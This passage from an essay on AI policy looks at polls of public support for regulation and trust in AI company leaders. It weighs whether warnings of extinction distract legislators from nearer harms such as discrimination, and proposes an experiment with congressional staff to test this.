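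The public also wants regulation. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Majorities across the political spectrum told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little. Support for stopping development depends on which alternatives a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent said that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause, against 31 per cent who wanted development to continue. When Quinnipiac included slowing down as an option, 47 per cent chose it, and 30 per cent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

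Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so if the labs hoped that warnings would win them enough trust to regulate themselves, they have failed with the public. But about half of Politico's respondents believed that the leaders meant what they said, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. These answers reflect the companies' reputations and are weak evidence of their motives.

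People seldom vote on their fear of extinction from AI. Only 6 per cent of Jain's respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 93 per cent of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, left AI off the list.

### Limited time and money

That lack of urgency makes studies of the public less useful for judging the critics' best argument. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when voters do not treat an issue as important, officials and organised interests mostly decide the policy. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* warned in 2023 that talk of extinction could distract regulators and researchers as well as the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple version of the claim that such talk distracts individuals, but says the effect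 on institutions' agendas, funding and expertise remains an open question.

A voter can worry about both extinction and discrimination, but a legislative committee has limited time for hearings. If it has eight days for hearings on AI and spends five on systems that might escape human control, it has three left for everything else. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together.

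Fear of extinction may have increased the total attention and money devoted to AI's risks, though critics often assume the total would have been the same without it. Britain called its summit largely out of concern about extreme risks, and without that concern there might have been no round table on fairness. Much of the money for AI safety comes from donors who would otherwise have spent it on malaria or farm animals, so their funding of work on extinction takes nothing from researchers who study discrimination. Distraction is most plausible for officials' time and government research budgets, which are harder to expand.

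Researchers know much less about officials' views than about voters'. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which surveyed elected local officials in 2022 and 2023, notes that studies of political elites are comparatively rare. But Britain's House of Lords has warned that exaggerated fears about existential risk must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

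An experiment with congressional staff could test distraction in legislatures more directly. Researchers could have half the staff read warnings of extinction, then ask all of them to divide a fixed number of hearing days among AI issues. If the staff who read the warnings gave fewer days to discrimination than the others did, critics would have evidence that studies of voters cannot provide, but they would still have to show that the lost hearings would have led to a law.
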